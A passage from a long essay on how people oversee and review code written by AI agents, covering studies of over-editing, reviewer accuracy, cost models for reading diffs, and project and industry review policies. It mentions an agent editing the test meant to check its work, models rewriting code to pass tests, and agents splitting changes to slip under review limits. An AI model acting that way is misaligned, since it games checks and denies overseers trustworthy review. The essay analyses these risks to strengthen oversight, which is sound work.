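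People who struggle to read code might do better reading a statement of what it does. This would help with proofs, where a person reads the specification, and with tests, where somebody has to confirm the expected results. Kaufman and Murali (2026) examined this idea in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They showed 86 Python programmers a series of short functions, each with an AI-written assertion about its result, and asked whether the assertion was right.

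The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions correctly but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as chance. Their confidence was around 4 out of 5 in both cases. One function returned the elements that two lists have in common, without repeats. A two-line assertion for it looked reasonable but wrongly required the repeats, so for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it required [1, 1] instead of the correct answer, [1].

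Explanations in English did not help overall. Bad ones lowered accuracy compared with good ones and raised confidence compared with none. Kaufman and Murali also asked ten programmers to think aloud. The programmers often compared the assertion with the function's description one clause at a time. Someone reading this way can miss an error in how the clauses work together.

TiCoder, a research system for generating code, gets better results by asking users about particular cases. It has a language model write several candidate programs, looks for inputs that give different outputs, and asks the user whether a proposed output is right. If the user wants a program that finds the elements two lists share, TiCoder might ask about lists with repeated elements. It then uses the answer to discard candidates. *Intent Formalization* (2026) summarises a trial in which 15 professional developers judged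 AI-written code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it, and found the work less demanding.

The two results are compatible. An assertion covers every input, so the reader has to imagine the case that breaks it. TiCoder supplies that case, which most of Dissanayake's participants failed to find. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), which reports the TiCoder trial, describes a task in which two participants wrote their own tests but could not find one that exposed the bug. Everyone who was shown a suitable test correctly judged that test.

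Fifteen people working on benchmark problems provide limited evidence, and TiCoder discards every correct program if the user gives a wrong answer. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* also warns that people might not have noticed if the proposed output had been wrong, and Kaufman and Murali's experiment suggests that many would not. It may be safer to have people write down the output they expect before they see the program's.

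Reading the tests before the code does not seem to be enough. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) cites a controlled experiment in which this order made no significant difference to the overall quality or number of review comments. A test file is more code to read, whereas an example shows what the program does. On the search page, few people would object to `end = start + 20` at a glance, but almost anyone would object to a page that lists 20 results under the caption "1–21 of 41" when it should list all 41.

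### What a detection count leaves out

Besides finding faults that a test might catch, a reader can decide that a change works perfectly but should not go in. Zhang and Sun (2026) argue in *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* that this decision is now where the effort of review lies. Writing code now takes little effort, but somebody still has to ask whether the project wants the feature, whether it conflicts with earlier design decisions, and who will maintain it. The diff is little help with these questions because it shows only the agent's final change, not the alternatives it tried or why it dropped them.

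Zhang and Sun propose a new way to submit changes and have not shown that it saves work, but other evidence supports their description of the problem. Watanabe and colleagues found that projects rejected agents' pull requests mainly for reasons of context, such as someone having a different solution or the change being too large, and less often because of flaws in the code. In another study, which Zhang and Sun cite, only 35.7% of the rejected pull requests that researchers inspected were clear failures by the agent. Some of the patches that METR's maintainers rejected had also resolved the issue and failed only on quality.

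Readers also use their knowledge of code outside the diff. Farrag looked at 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 repositories and found that 6.5% named something that already existed elsewhere in the repository. In one case, an agent had documented how to evaluate data, and a reviewer pointed out a more commonly used function in another file. The true share is probably higher, since Farrag's method detects only names it can match and so misses many references.

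The odds of such a comment rise by about a third for every tenfold increase in the number of code files in the repository. The pattern was similar for pull requests written by people, so it is not specific to agents. An agent could also search the repository for these things, but it would have to know to look, and unwritten conventions are hard to search for.

People also learn from reading code changes. Someone who has worked through a change is better prepared to fix it in an emergency, and passing tests don't provide that preparation. Some of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed worried about losing this benefit. One said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now generated everything for them.

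A team can name an approver for every change so that someone is accountable when something breaks, but this does little to prevent the harm if the approver could not have judged the change. One participant in the experiment admitted to accepting code without understanding all of it because the expected output looked right and the tests passed, which would have counted as human approval under most company rules.

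A developer who only approves the finished diff also takes responsibility late. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. Besides reviewing the results, the developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, and watched what it did. For example, if a developer and an agent have agreed to fix one missing result without changing the search settings, the developer can tell that a changed timeout in the diff breaks that agreement.

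## Whether smaller edits are more correct or only easier to review

Osmani's advice to break an agent's work into small pieces assumes that small changes are easier both to get right and to review. Programmers find smaller edits easier to review when the edits are repairs to short functions. Telling models to leave the rest of the code alone raises the share of correct repairs by only about two percentage points, though the tests used to measure this would miss much of the harm that extra code can do. In real projects, long patches fail more often than short ones, probably in large part because they tend to be for harder tasks.

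### Measuring unnecessary edits

Researchers need to know the smallest repair that works to tell whether a repair is larger than necessary. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, knew it because they introduced the faults themselves. They took 400 short Python functions from BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks with tests, and made one or two small changes to each, such as replacing `<` with `<=` or shifting an index by one. Undoing those changes repairs the function. The functions average about ten lines, and no repair changes more than two lines. Half of the repairs change a single token (a name, number, operator or punctuation mark).

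A model over-edits when its repair works but changes more code than the smallest sufficient repair. The measure of this starts with edit distance, the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into another. Dividing by the number of tokens in the longer version gives d. Then:

excess edit distance = d(model output, faulty code) − d(known repair, faulty code)

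Suppose a function should return every score of 50 or more, but has `>` where it needs `>=`:

```python
return [s for s in scores if s > 50]
```

This line has 12 tokens and the known repair replaces one of them, so its distance is 1/12, or 0.08. A model might write this instead:

```python
if scores is None:
    return []
return [s for s in scores if s >= 50]
```

This version has 20 tokens, eight of them inserted and one replaced, so its distance is 9/20 = 0.45 and its excess is 0.45 − 0.08 = 0.37. Both repairs return the same result for any list of scores. But if a fault elsewhere means there is no list, the short version stops with an error, while the long one returns an empty list, which could hide the fault.

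In one of the 400 tasks, the planted fault was an off-by-one error in a single line. GPT-5.4 removed five lines and added 60 that checked the inputs, converted data types, handled missing numbers and resampled a curve. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line fix. Zhu and colleagues gave this function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, the median repair added between 2 and 60 lines, depending on the model, and newer models did not always make smaller repairs than the ones they replaced.

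### Which repairs programmers would rather review

Three programmers with five to ten years of experience compared 100 pairs of passing repairs, without knowing which models had written them, and chose the repair in each pair that was easier to review. When there was a clear majority, it chose the repair with the lower excess distance 94.8% of the time. A second measure, which counts added branches and nesting, matched the majority's choice only 72.7% of the time, so these programmers seem to have cared more about how much had changed than about how complicated the result was.

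This is good evidence about preference, although the three participants were acquaintances of the researchers and saw only short functions. It does not show that they would find more faults in a smaller edit, because nobody asked them to look for faults and every repair had already passed its tests. Few experiments have counted the faults people find in short and long changes, and their results are mixed.

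A high excess distance can also come from a different but reasonable fix. One person examined 100 passing repairs with high excess distances and judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternatives and four were unclear.

### Telling a model to keep the original code

Zhu and colleagues tested whether smaller edits are more correct by comparing two prompts. One ended with "Fix and complete my function", and the other added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". They compared the prompts in 50 settings, counting a model with extended reasoning separately from the same model without it.

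The added clause reduced the mean excess distance from 0.195 to 0.131, or from roughly 21 unnecessary token edits to 14 in a function of average length. The pass rate rose from 81.5% to 83.7%, a gain of 2.3 points before rounding (95% interval about 1.5 to 3). Edits shrank in all 50 settings, but the pass rate rose in only 40. GPT-5.4 with reasoning went from 72.3% to 81.0%, while DeepSeek R1 fell from 82.0% to 78.2%.

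The gain may come from a hint in the clause rather than from the smaller edits. The clause implies that most of the code is right, which is useful to the model when the fault is one wrong token. Someone reporting a bug in a real project often doesn't know whether most of the code is right.

When the researchers tried several wordings of the repair instruction on Qwen3-14B, an open model, the wording that produced the smallest edits did not produce the most correct ones. A limit of three changed lines gave the lowest excess distance, 0.024, but its pass rate of 79.3% was close to the 79.0% for the plain request. Telling the model to find the fault before fixing it gave the highest pass rate, 81.3%, with a higher excess distance of 0.050. The pass rates differ by fewer than ten tasks out of 400, so the differences may be chance.

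A similar instruction had less predictable effects on older models. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to fix faulty Python and Verilog, a language for designing chips, with minimal changes. GPT-4's pass rate rose from 84.5% to 86.9% on Python but fell from 69.5% to 56.0% on Verilog. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved on both.

Comparing models with one another suggests a much stronger link. With the plain request in Zhu and colleagues' study, the five settings with the lowest excess distances passed 90 to 92% of the tasks, and the five with the highest passed 71 to 77%. But the first five all use Claude models and the other five all use OpenAI models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of edit size from other differences between the two companies' models.

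Larger edits may cause faults because a model that rewrites correct code has to get it right again. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?*, using a type of model that can fill several gaps in a text together instead of writing it from beginning to end. On 142 tasks that needed edits in several places, the researchers marked the exact regions to change, and the model succeeded on 25.4%. When they made every region one line wider, so that the model also had to reproduce neighbouring code, it succeeded on only 7.7%.

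That is a large effect, but it comes from a weak and unusual model. Today's coding agents can copy a correct line much more reliably. The experiment also shows that an edit can be too small, since success fell to 6.3% when the researchers left out one region that needed changing.

### What five tests can miss

Extra code lowers the pass rate only if it breaks something the tests check. GPT-5.4's 60 added lines mostly handle unusual inputs. Five tests with ordinary inputs would run few of those branches, and wouldn't detect one that returned a plausible number where the original function would have stopped with an error. The small gain in pass rate is therefore compatible with a much larger difference in behaviour.

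Zhu and colleagues have some evidence of that difference. They had GPT-5.5 examine 8,195 passing repairs by five models and label how each went beyond the known repair. One label was for repairs that changed what a function returns or its side effects, such as the files it writes.

| Excess edit distance | Passing repairs | Share that changed outputs or side effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or below | 2,644 | 1.6% |
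| Up to 0.1 | 1,432 | 17.9% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 2,083 | 29.3% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 1,506 | 32.9% |
| 0.5 or more | 530 | 36.4% |

These shares imply that about one passing repair in five changed the function's behaviour in a way that fixing the planted fault did not require. In one case, the function was supposed to write measurements of processor use to a file, one record per line, but GPT-5.5's repair wrote them all as a single list. The repair passed the tests, but it would break any program that reads the file line by line.

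The labels are less reliable than test results. GPT-5.5 judged the changes from diffs without running the code, and when five models labelled a sample, they agreed only moderately about this category. Some of the changes may also be improvements. But the pattern fits Goel and colleagues' finding, from running code, that most of the untested blocks they probed in agents' patches changed what the program did. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), which compares passing patches with the developers' fixes by running both, also warns that repairs can come with extra changes in behaviour.

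The table also shows that the largest relative increase comes with the first small excess. Repairs with an excess of up to 0.1 changed behaviour about eleven times as often as those with none, and the largest edits did so about twice as often as repairs with an excess of up to 0.1. Removing the last few unnecessary lines may therefore improve correctness more than cutting a bloated repair in half.

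### Training models to edit less

Instructions work only if someone remembers to give them, so Zhu and colleagues also tried to build the habit into a small open model, Qwen3-4B. They compared several methods, including these two:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** trained the model to reproduce the known repairs. It then fixed 93.2% of functions with familiar kinds of fault, but only 45.8% of those with new kinds. Its score on a general programming benchmark fell from 32.6% to 17.7%.
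- **Reinforcement learning** let the model attempt its own repairs, and rewarded those that passed the tests and stayed small. It fixed 80.2% of functions with familiar faults and 78.2% of those with new ones, with an excess distance of 0.050 on the new faults. Its general programming score hardly changed.

The supervised model had apparently learned to undo particular faults, while the other had learned to keep edits small, which it could apply elsewhere. But the reward penalized size so heavily that a passing repair with an excess above 0.3 scored lower than a repair that failed, and few teams would agree with that ranking.

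When the researchers rewarded the model only for passing, it fixed 73.5% of the functions with new faults and had an excess of 0.189. Adding the penalty for large edits seems to have improved correctness by nearly five points. But a reward based on edit size alone produced a pass rate of 77.5%, which the researchers attribute mainly to how they built the tasks. If the right repair is always small, a model that changes little is more likely to find it.

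The trained models were then tested on real bugs in Java programs. The smaller model's repairs shrank by about a third, from 51.9 to 35.3 edited tokens, and its pass rate fell from 7.4% to 7.0%. A larger model's repairs shrank from 40.3 to 34.5 tokens, and its pass rate fell from 14.9% to 14.5%. Editing less did not make these models more correct, although they fixed so few bugs that the test could easily have missed a small effect.

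Ke and colleagues ran a similar comparison, training models of two sizes with and without a penalty for large edits and keeping everything else the same. They also counted the repairs that passed the tests and changed no more lines than the known repair.

| Model and language | Passed, no penalty | Passed, with penalty | Passed and minimal, no penalty | Passed and minimal, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
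| Small, Python | 80.5% | 79.1% | 34.3% | 68.0% |
| Larger, Python | 89.8% | 91.2% | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| Small, Verilog | 47.9% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 37.4% |
| Larger, Verilog | 68.4% | 68.7% | 8.5% | 68.1% |

The penalty made minimal repairs far more common, in one case eight times as common, but changed the pass rate by between −1.5 and +4.7 points. A model can therefore learn to edit much less with little change in correctness, as measured by tests. Without the penalty, edits grew during training as the models learned to rewrite large parts of a program to make it pass the tests. This may be one reason commercial models over-edit, if their makers also reward them mainly for passing tests.

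Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026) report a larger gain in correctness in *PAFT*. They marked which tokens of a faulty program a model should preserve and which it should change. In the best case, this raised the pass rate by 65.6% relative to ordinary fine-tuning and also made edits smaller. But marking the tokens also teaches a model where faults tend to be, so the gain may have come from better diagnosis. The pass rates were also low in absolute terms, with one model's fixes passing the tests for 10.1% of a set of real bugs.

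### Long patches and harder tasks

Agents fail much more often on issues that need a long fix. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) reports that agents resolved 48% of issues when the developers' fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, but under 10% when it changed more than a hundred. In *MobileDev-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of issues in mobile apps, the median human fix was 7 lines for the issues that agents resolved and 106 lines for the rest. In *RealSWE* (2026), new features needed an average of 187 changed lines, compared with 82 for bug fixes, and every model did worse on features.

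All of these figures use the size of the human fix, so they measure the task rather than the agent's choices. They show that large jobs are hard, but not that an agent would have done better by writing less.

In *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), a paper from Fujitsu, the agent's patches of one to four lines resolved their SWE-bench Verified issues 81.7% of the time, compared with 41.7% for patches of more than a hundred lines. After the researchers adjusted for how often other systems had resolved the same issues, patch size no longer made a statistically significant difference. This supports the explanation that larger patches fail more often because the issues are harder, but it doesn't rule out a separate effect of size. If most systems fail on the same issues because they over-edit, those issues would look harder, and the adjustment would hide the effect of size.

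Another problem with pull request records is that projects reject good code for many reasons. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, compared merged and unmerged pull requests among 33,596 by agents. The unmerged ones tended to be only slightly larger. In a random pair of one merged and one unmerged pull request, the unmerged one would be larger about 59% of the time. The researchers also write that each additional line lowers the odds of merging by about 1%, but their coefficient implies a drop of only about 3% for 10,000 lines.

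They then read 600 of the rejected pull requests. Nobody had given 228 of them any meaningful attention, 142 duplicated other work, 99 failed the automated checks, and 34 were incorrect or incomplete. Size can also matter for reasons unrelated to correctness. One maintainer wrote, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs". *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) also reports that larger changes were merged less often, after allowing for which agent wrote them and how much reviewers engaged. The burden on reviewers would explain that result at least as well as faulty code would.

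Comparing several patches for the same issue controls for difficulty. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) does this for two issues from SWE-bench Verified. In its method, one agent reviews the code and another challenges the review before the main agent edits anything. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

One issue in the astronomy library astropy was a request for a new option when writing tables. An agent working without reviewers added it in 24 lines, and its patch passed the hidden tests. With the review method, the reviewing agent asked what would happen if a user read a table separately. The second agent didn't object that this was out of scope, so the main agent wrote a new reading method and removed an existing setting. The resulting 32-line patch failed the tests. Qiu and Gill blame the additions but do not say which one broke the tests.

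The other issue came from matplotlib, a plotting library. Clearing a chart made hidden axis labels reappear. An agent without reviewers wrote a 45-line patch that restored the right settings after the program had wiped them, and an agent using a different review method wrote a similar patch of 50 lines. Both patches failed. Qiu and Gill's method led the agent to the code that wiped the settings, and a change of about 20 lines there passed.

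The shorter patch was correct both times, but only the astropy case is about over-editing. In the matplotlib case, the patch was short because the agent had found the cause of the bug, and an instruction to keep the 45-line patch small would not have helped find that cause. The researchers also picked both cases as illustrations. The same review method that made the astropy patch incorrect resolved 75.2% of all 500 issues, compared with 71.6% for the agent without reviewers.

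### When a minimal edit is the wrong aim

An instruction to keep the original code is useful for fixing local faults, the only kind Zhu and colleagues studied. They deliberately excluded refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and new features. Those requests call for larger changes, and an agent asked to reorganise a module would fail the task if it made the smallest possible edit.

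A small edit can also fix a bug in one place and leave it in others. Suppose three pages of the example site had each copied the calculation that loses the last result. The smallest diff that makes the failing test pass would fix only the search page. Fixing all three copies takes a longer diff, and moving the calculation into one shared function takes a longer one still, but either would be better. A short change to shared code needs more care than its length suggests, because it affects everything that uses that code. The matplotlib fix had fewer lines than the patches that failed, but it changed a lower-level part of the library.

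Missing validation is harder to judge. The most common form of over-editing was adding broad checks and fallbacks, which appeared in 64.2% of the repairs with the highest excess. The benchmark counts those checks as unnecessary because it treats the original function as correct, including its lack of checks. But in a function that opens whatever file a visitor names, a check against path traversal may be the most important part of the repair. Whether such a check belongs in the diff depends on where the input comes from, which an agent may not be able to tell from the function alone.

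The goal is therefore the smallest edit that satisfies the whole request. The smallest edit that passes the tests may not do this, since deleting a feature or special-casing a test's input can take very few lines. New tests should not count against a repair, because they lengthen the diff but give the reader more evidence for judging the repair.

### How the two effects compare

The over-editing study's two main figures, 94.8% agreement and a 2.3-point gain, can't be compared in size because they measure different things. The 94.8% is how often programmers preferred the smaller of two repairs, and it doesn't measure how much time the smaller repair saved them. The 2.3-point gain is the increase in repairs that passed their tests.

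For a team that runs the tests before merging, most of those 2.3 points only save retries, since the tests would have rejected the failed repairs anyway. The team also needs to know how many wrong repairs still pass. The instruction cut failures from 18.5% to 16.3% of repairs, or by about 12%. If tests catch the same share of wrong repairs whatever the size of the edit, the number of wrong repairs that pass should also fall by roughly 12%.

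Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment resolved 39% of the defects that had passed the checks. A reader who does equally well leaves 61% of the wrong repairs in place, and a 12% drop in the number of wrong repairs would reduce that to about 54% of the original total. Catching 46% instead of 39% would have the same effect. So if smaller edits help readers catch even seven percentage points more faults, the benefit to review would match the gain in correctness that the tests recorded, but nobody has measured whether they do. The estimate also leaves out changes in behaviour that the tests could not detect, which would add to the case that smaller edits are more correct.

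All of this applies to functions of about ten lines, where a reader can take in even an over-edited repair at one sitting. The effects on readers and on correctness could both be much larger in a diff of a thousand lines, but there is no known smallest edit to compare with at that scale. For short functions, one experiment could measure both effects. Researchers would plant the same fault in a minimal and an over-edited repair of the same bug, count how many readers find it in each, and run both repairs on a wide range of inputs to see what else had changed.

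## Deciding which changes may be merged unread

Experiments have not settled whether readers catch more faults in smaller diffs, but teams still have to decide what to merge. A team can ask five questions about each change or kind of change, and merge it unread only if all the answers are good.

### Five questions, in order

1. Is the specification complete, and did someone other than the agent write it? The specification may be a written request, a formal statement or an older program to match. Few are complete, so a practical test is whether a stranger could use it to decide if a given result is right. If the agent wrote or edited the specification, a person has to read it first, because every later check depends on it.
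2. Are the deciding tests out of the agent's reach? They are if the build runs them from a protected copy and the agent has never seen some of them. If the agent changed a test, a person reads the test diff alongside the results of the four-way test check.
3. Does the change stay within the request? The build can compare the diff with a list of allowed files, dependencies and permissions, and run the old and new versions on the same inputs. Anything the request does not explain goes to a person.
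4. Can the team undo the change quickly? Reverting code takes minutes, but somebody has to notice the fault first, and a revert restores only the code. It does not bring back deleted records or recall a payment. Releasing a change to 1% of visitors first limits the damage in the meantime.
5. What is the worst the change could do? That depends on what the code can reach, whatever the change is for. The search page's repair is about a missing result, but its function can fetch private documents, so the worst outcome is a leak. If the function could reach only public documents, the same diff would be far less dangerous.

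The search page change fails the second question because the agent edited the test meant to check its work. Making a slow sorting function faster would be a better candidate for merging unread. The old function defines the correct output, the team can protect the function's tests from edits by the agent, and the function has no access to files or the network. If the diff touches nothing else and the team can revert it in minutes, reading it would add little.

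When a change gets a bad answer, a reader may need to read only the part of the diff that caused it. But if the worst outcome is both serious and permanent, a person should read the whole diff. Monperrus also keeps human approval for high-risk changes. For the many changes between these extremes, a team can compare the time reading takes with the losses it prevents.

### What reading costs and what it saves

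Reading pays when:

chance of a fault after checks × share of faults reading finds × loss per fault > cost of reading

The loss is the harm the team avoids by catching the fault before the merge. It may be very small if users report the fault within an hour and someone reverts the change at once.

Suppose a small diff takes 15 minutes to read at $100 an hour, 2% of the changes that pass the checks are faulty, and readers find 40% of those faults, close to the 39% in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Reading 100 such changes costs $2,500 and finds, on average, 0.8 of the two faults they contain, or $3,125 per fault found. Reading saves money if the average fault would cost more than that once merged. The table shows how this break-even loss varies. All its numbers are illustrative.

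| Change | Cost of reading | Chance of a fault | Share found | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small diff | $25 | 2% | 40% | $3,125 |
| Large diff, same chance of a fault | $100 | 2% | 20% | $25,000 |
| Large diff, four times the chance | $100 | 8% | 20% | $6,250 |
| Small diff, weak tests | $25 | 20% | 40% | $312.50 |

The large diff in the second row costs four times as much to read, and its reader is half as likely to find a fault, so the break-even loss is eight times higher. This makes a large diff a better candidate for merging unread than a small one, which seems perverse. The row assumes that the extra code brings no extra faults. If the chance of a fault instead rises in proportion to the cost of reading, as in the third row, the break-even loss is only twice that of the small diff. The 20% is also a guess.

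The chance of a fault is the hardest number to estimate, and 2% may be far too low. Audits of SWE-bench Verified rejected 20% to 25% of the patches that had passed its tests. If the rate is 20%, reading a small diff pays when the average fault would cost more than about $300, which is only three hours of a programmer's time.

The formula also omits what the team learns from reading, and the time lost to false alarms and to changes waiting in a queue. A team that wants to know its own code should read somewhat more than the formula implies.

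### Rare, severe and concealed faults

The comparison is unreliable when a fault is very rare and very expensive. Suppose a leak would cost a company $50 million. If one change in 100,000 causes such a leak, and readers would catch 40% of these leaks, reading is worth $200 a change, or eight times what it costs. If the rate is one in a million, reading is worth $20 a change, which is less than it costs. An ordinary team can't tell these rates apart. By the rule of three, it would need 300,000 merges without a leak to show that the rate is below one in 100,000. Twenty developers working at the pace of the company that He and colleagues studied would take 28 years to produce that many. A company that could not survive a $50 million loss should also give that loss more weight than its average cost per change implies.

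Another problem with multiplying averages is that it overstates the savings from reading if readers mostly catch the cheap faults and miss the expensive ones. Dissanayake's participants caught 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another. Suppose half of a team's faults cost $1,000 each and readers catch 75% of them, while the other half cost $100,000 each and readers catch 8%. Reading then saves an average of $4,375 per fault. Multiplying the average detection rate (41.5%) by the average loss ($50,500) gives about $21,000, nearly five times the actual figure.

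Someone who hides a fault on purpose can also adapt to the team's rules. If the team merges diffs of under fifty lines unread, an attacker can put a back door in a forty-line diff, so the past fault rate of short diffs doesn't measure that risk. The readers' 40% doesn't apply either, because nobody had disguised the defects in that experiment. For deliberate faults, a team should disregard the formula and decide whether to read a change based on what its code can access.

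### Auditing a sample of unread merges

A team that merges changes unread can check its assumptions by reading some of them afterwards. It draws the sample at random from everything it merged unread, and someone who had no part in the work reads each change in it. If the readers find no faults, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the fault rate, with an adjustment for the faults that readers miss:

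highest plausible fault rate ≈ 3 ÷ (changes read × share of faults reading finds)

If the team reads 60 changes and finds no faults, the fault rate is probably below 5%, assuming readers catch every fault. If they catch only 40% of faults, the limit is 12.5%. Finding one fault among the 60 would raise these limits to about 8% and 19%.

A clean audit of 60 changes therefore can't confirm the 2% in the cost comparison. That would take a clean audit of 375 changes if readers find 40% of faults. Making each reading more thorough may take less work. No author is waiting for the auditor's approval, so the auditor has time to run the code on unusual inputs and compare it with the old version. If this doubled the share of faults found to 80%, a clean audit of 60 would lower the limit to about 6%. The team can estimate this share by planting faults, as it can for its ordinary reviewers.

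Reading sixty pull requests at 15 minutes each takes 15 hours. The team of twenty above would produce about 880 a month, and reading them all would take 220 hours. The team should audit different kinds of change separately, because fifty clean changes to documentation are no evidence that changes to payment code are clean.

Auditing a random sample of merges is very unlikely to catch a single back door. If one of 2,000 merges contains it, a sample of 60 has a 3% chance of including that merge, and the auditor would still have to recognise it. By then, the code would have been running for some time.

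### Reading part of a diff

When reviewers read only part of a change, the most useful parts to read are the specification, the test diff, changes to dependencies and permissions, and any code that handles logins, payments or private data. Fixed rules in the build should select these parts, because an AI agent could leave out important ones.

On the search page, the reader would see the changed assertions and the line with `private=True`. The looser caption check would probably lead them to the wrong caption. They wouldn't see the longer timeout.

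This can greatly improve the cost comparison for a large diff. Suppose the selected lines take $10 of the reader's time instead of $100, contain half of the faults, and are short enough for the reader to find 40% of those. The break-even loss falls from $25,000 to $2,500 (10 ÷ (0.02 × 0.5 × 0.4)). These numbers are illustrative too, and a real team would have to find out how many of its faults are in the selected lines. Some serious faults will be in the lines nobody reads. For example, vinext mixed up different visitors' requests, and a rule that looks for login code could easily miss the lines responsible.

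### What splitting a change gains and costs

A team that splits a large change into several pull requests can, for example, read the one that adds a permission and merge the others unread if they pass the automated checks. It can later undo one part without losing the rest. Splitting the change may also lead reviewers to raise fewer false alarms, as it did in di Biase and colleagues' experiment.

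Splitting a change leaves the total amount of code the same, so it saves reading time only if some parts go unread. If four parts cost $25 each to read and readers find 40% of the faults instead of 20%, the break-even loss for the whole change falls from $25,000 to $12,500. But Di Biase's reviewers did not find more faults after the split, so a team shouldn't count on that gain.

Splitting a change also has drawbacks. Each part has to work when the team merges it, which may require temporary code, and a fault that depends on two parts is no longer visible in any one diff. One pull request might add a `private` option to the search function and another might pass a visitor's parameters to it. Each would look reasonable by itself, but together they could let a visitor set `private`. The team should test the combined result, and a reader should be able to see it as a single diff. If a team exempts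 short diffs from reading, it also has to count the combined length of related ones, or an agent could merge a thousand unread lines in parts of forty.

### Open-source projects that require the contributor to read

LLVM, an open-source project that develops compilers and related tools, allows contributors to use AI but requires them to read everything it produces before they ask for a review, and to be able to answer questions about it. The policy is meant to protect maintainers' time. Its "golden rule" is that a change must be worth more to the project than the time maintainers spend reviewing it. The policy calls contributions that don't meet this standard "extractive".

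LLVM's rule resembles the formula above but leads to a different decision when a change isn't worth reading. Under the formula, a team would merge the change unread, whereas LLVM's maintainers ask the contributor to justify or improve it and may eventually close the discussion. That makes sense for a project that receives code from strangers, who may not be around to repair it.

An early draft of the policy would have limited newcomers to 150 lines of non-test code, according to It's FOSS, a news site about open-source software. Kleckner was still discussing the wording in January in *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it* (2026). The current policy has no fixed limit. It advises contributors to make a change smaller, simpler or more useful, and lets maintainers judge the result. It also bans agents that act without human approval, except for a bot that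 maintains build files. One of its examples of a good contribution includes a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks compiler optimisations, but contributors must still read the code even when they have a proof.

The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* similarly requires the person who submits AI-generated code to review all of it and take full responsibility for it. That person adds a "Signed-off-by" line to certify their right to contribute the code, and an AI agent may not add one. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the rule came out of a 2025 meeting where maintainers agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch.

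When an AI assistant finds a bug in the kernel, it must try to demonstrate the bug, write a fix, check that the fix works and state anything it could not test. Maintainers introduced these requirements because they were wasting time on unverified reports. Contributors must also disclose that they used AI, but since July 2026 they no longer have to name the model. Brauner (2026) argued in *coding-assistants* that naming the model gave companies free advertising and maintainers little information. Neither project's policy includes information on whether it has reduced the number of faults.

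### Security and safety standards

At its highest level, SLSA's *Source*, part of a standard for protecting software from tampering, requires two trusted persons to agree to every change. It defines a trusted person as a human, so an agent's approval does not count. The rule is meant to stop one insider from changing the software alone, and SLSA (2025) calls two-party review the strongest control it has against many such threats. SLSA requires two-party review only at that level because small projects may have only one maintainer. It also suggests that reviewers concentrate on properties relevant to security, which would allow partial reading.

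If an agent edits a change after its approval, SLSA requires people to review the new version. SLSA makes an exception for a "trusted robot", such as a bot that updates dependencies, but only if no single person can influence its identity and code. A coding agent that takes instructions from whoever writes its prompt does not obviously qualify.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) requires companies that handle payment cards to review code before release. The review can be automated, manual or both, so a company could meet this requirement without anyone reading the diff. If a company uses manual review, someone other than the author must do it and management must approve the result. Another requirement separates the roles of developing software and running it, so that only reviewed and approved changes are released and two people would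 have to collude to hide something.

The Council recommends that reviewers look for undocumented features such as back doors, which would include the `preview` condition. It also recommends reading small amounts of code at a time because review is tiring, though it cites no evidence for this. *P.4.1 Security code review* in P-SSCRM, a framework for managing software supply chain risks, is stricter. It applies peer review to AI-generated code and calls manual review essential for finding deliberately planted vulnerabilities.

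*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes DO-333, a supplement to the certification standard for aircraft software. DO-333 lets a company replace some tests with formal verification, which relies on proofs, but the company must also look for extraneous code, meaning code that no requirement calls for. The supplement specifies "review or analysis (other than formal)" for this search because no practical proof tool finds all such code. Proof tools can't find every missing requirement either, so engineers have to check by hand that the requirements are complete.

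Airbus replaced some tests with proofs for parts of the software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M. Its engineers still read the code to find parts that could never run. Moy, Ledinot and their coauthors report that the proofs took less effort overall than the tests, mainly because the proofs made maintenance easier. Several of these writers worked for companies that used or sold these methods, so they had an interest in the result.

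### Company rules at OpenAI and Amazon

One OpenAI team has made it optional for a person to read a change before it is merged. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how three engineers, later seven, had Codex write every line of a new product. In five months the agents produced about a million lines, and the team merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Agents review one another's work and often merge their own changes. Lopopolo argues that agents work much faster than people can read, so "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that merging this way would be irresponsible for a team that produces less code.

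He estimates that the product took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, and hundreds of people at OpenAI have used it. But he gives no fault rate, and some of the work came after the merge. The team spent every Friday cleaning up poor code until it set agents to do this continuously. Agents also wrote the tests and the settings that run them, which is a poor answer to the second question unless people protected the tests that decide whether a change is merged. The team does better on the last two questions, because the product was an internal trial version with a few outside testers and the team could correct it quickly. A bank using the same method could lose much more from a fault.

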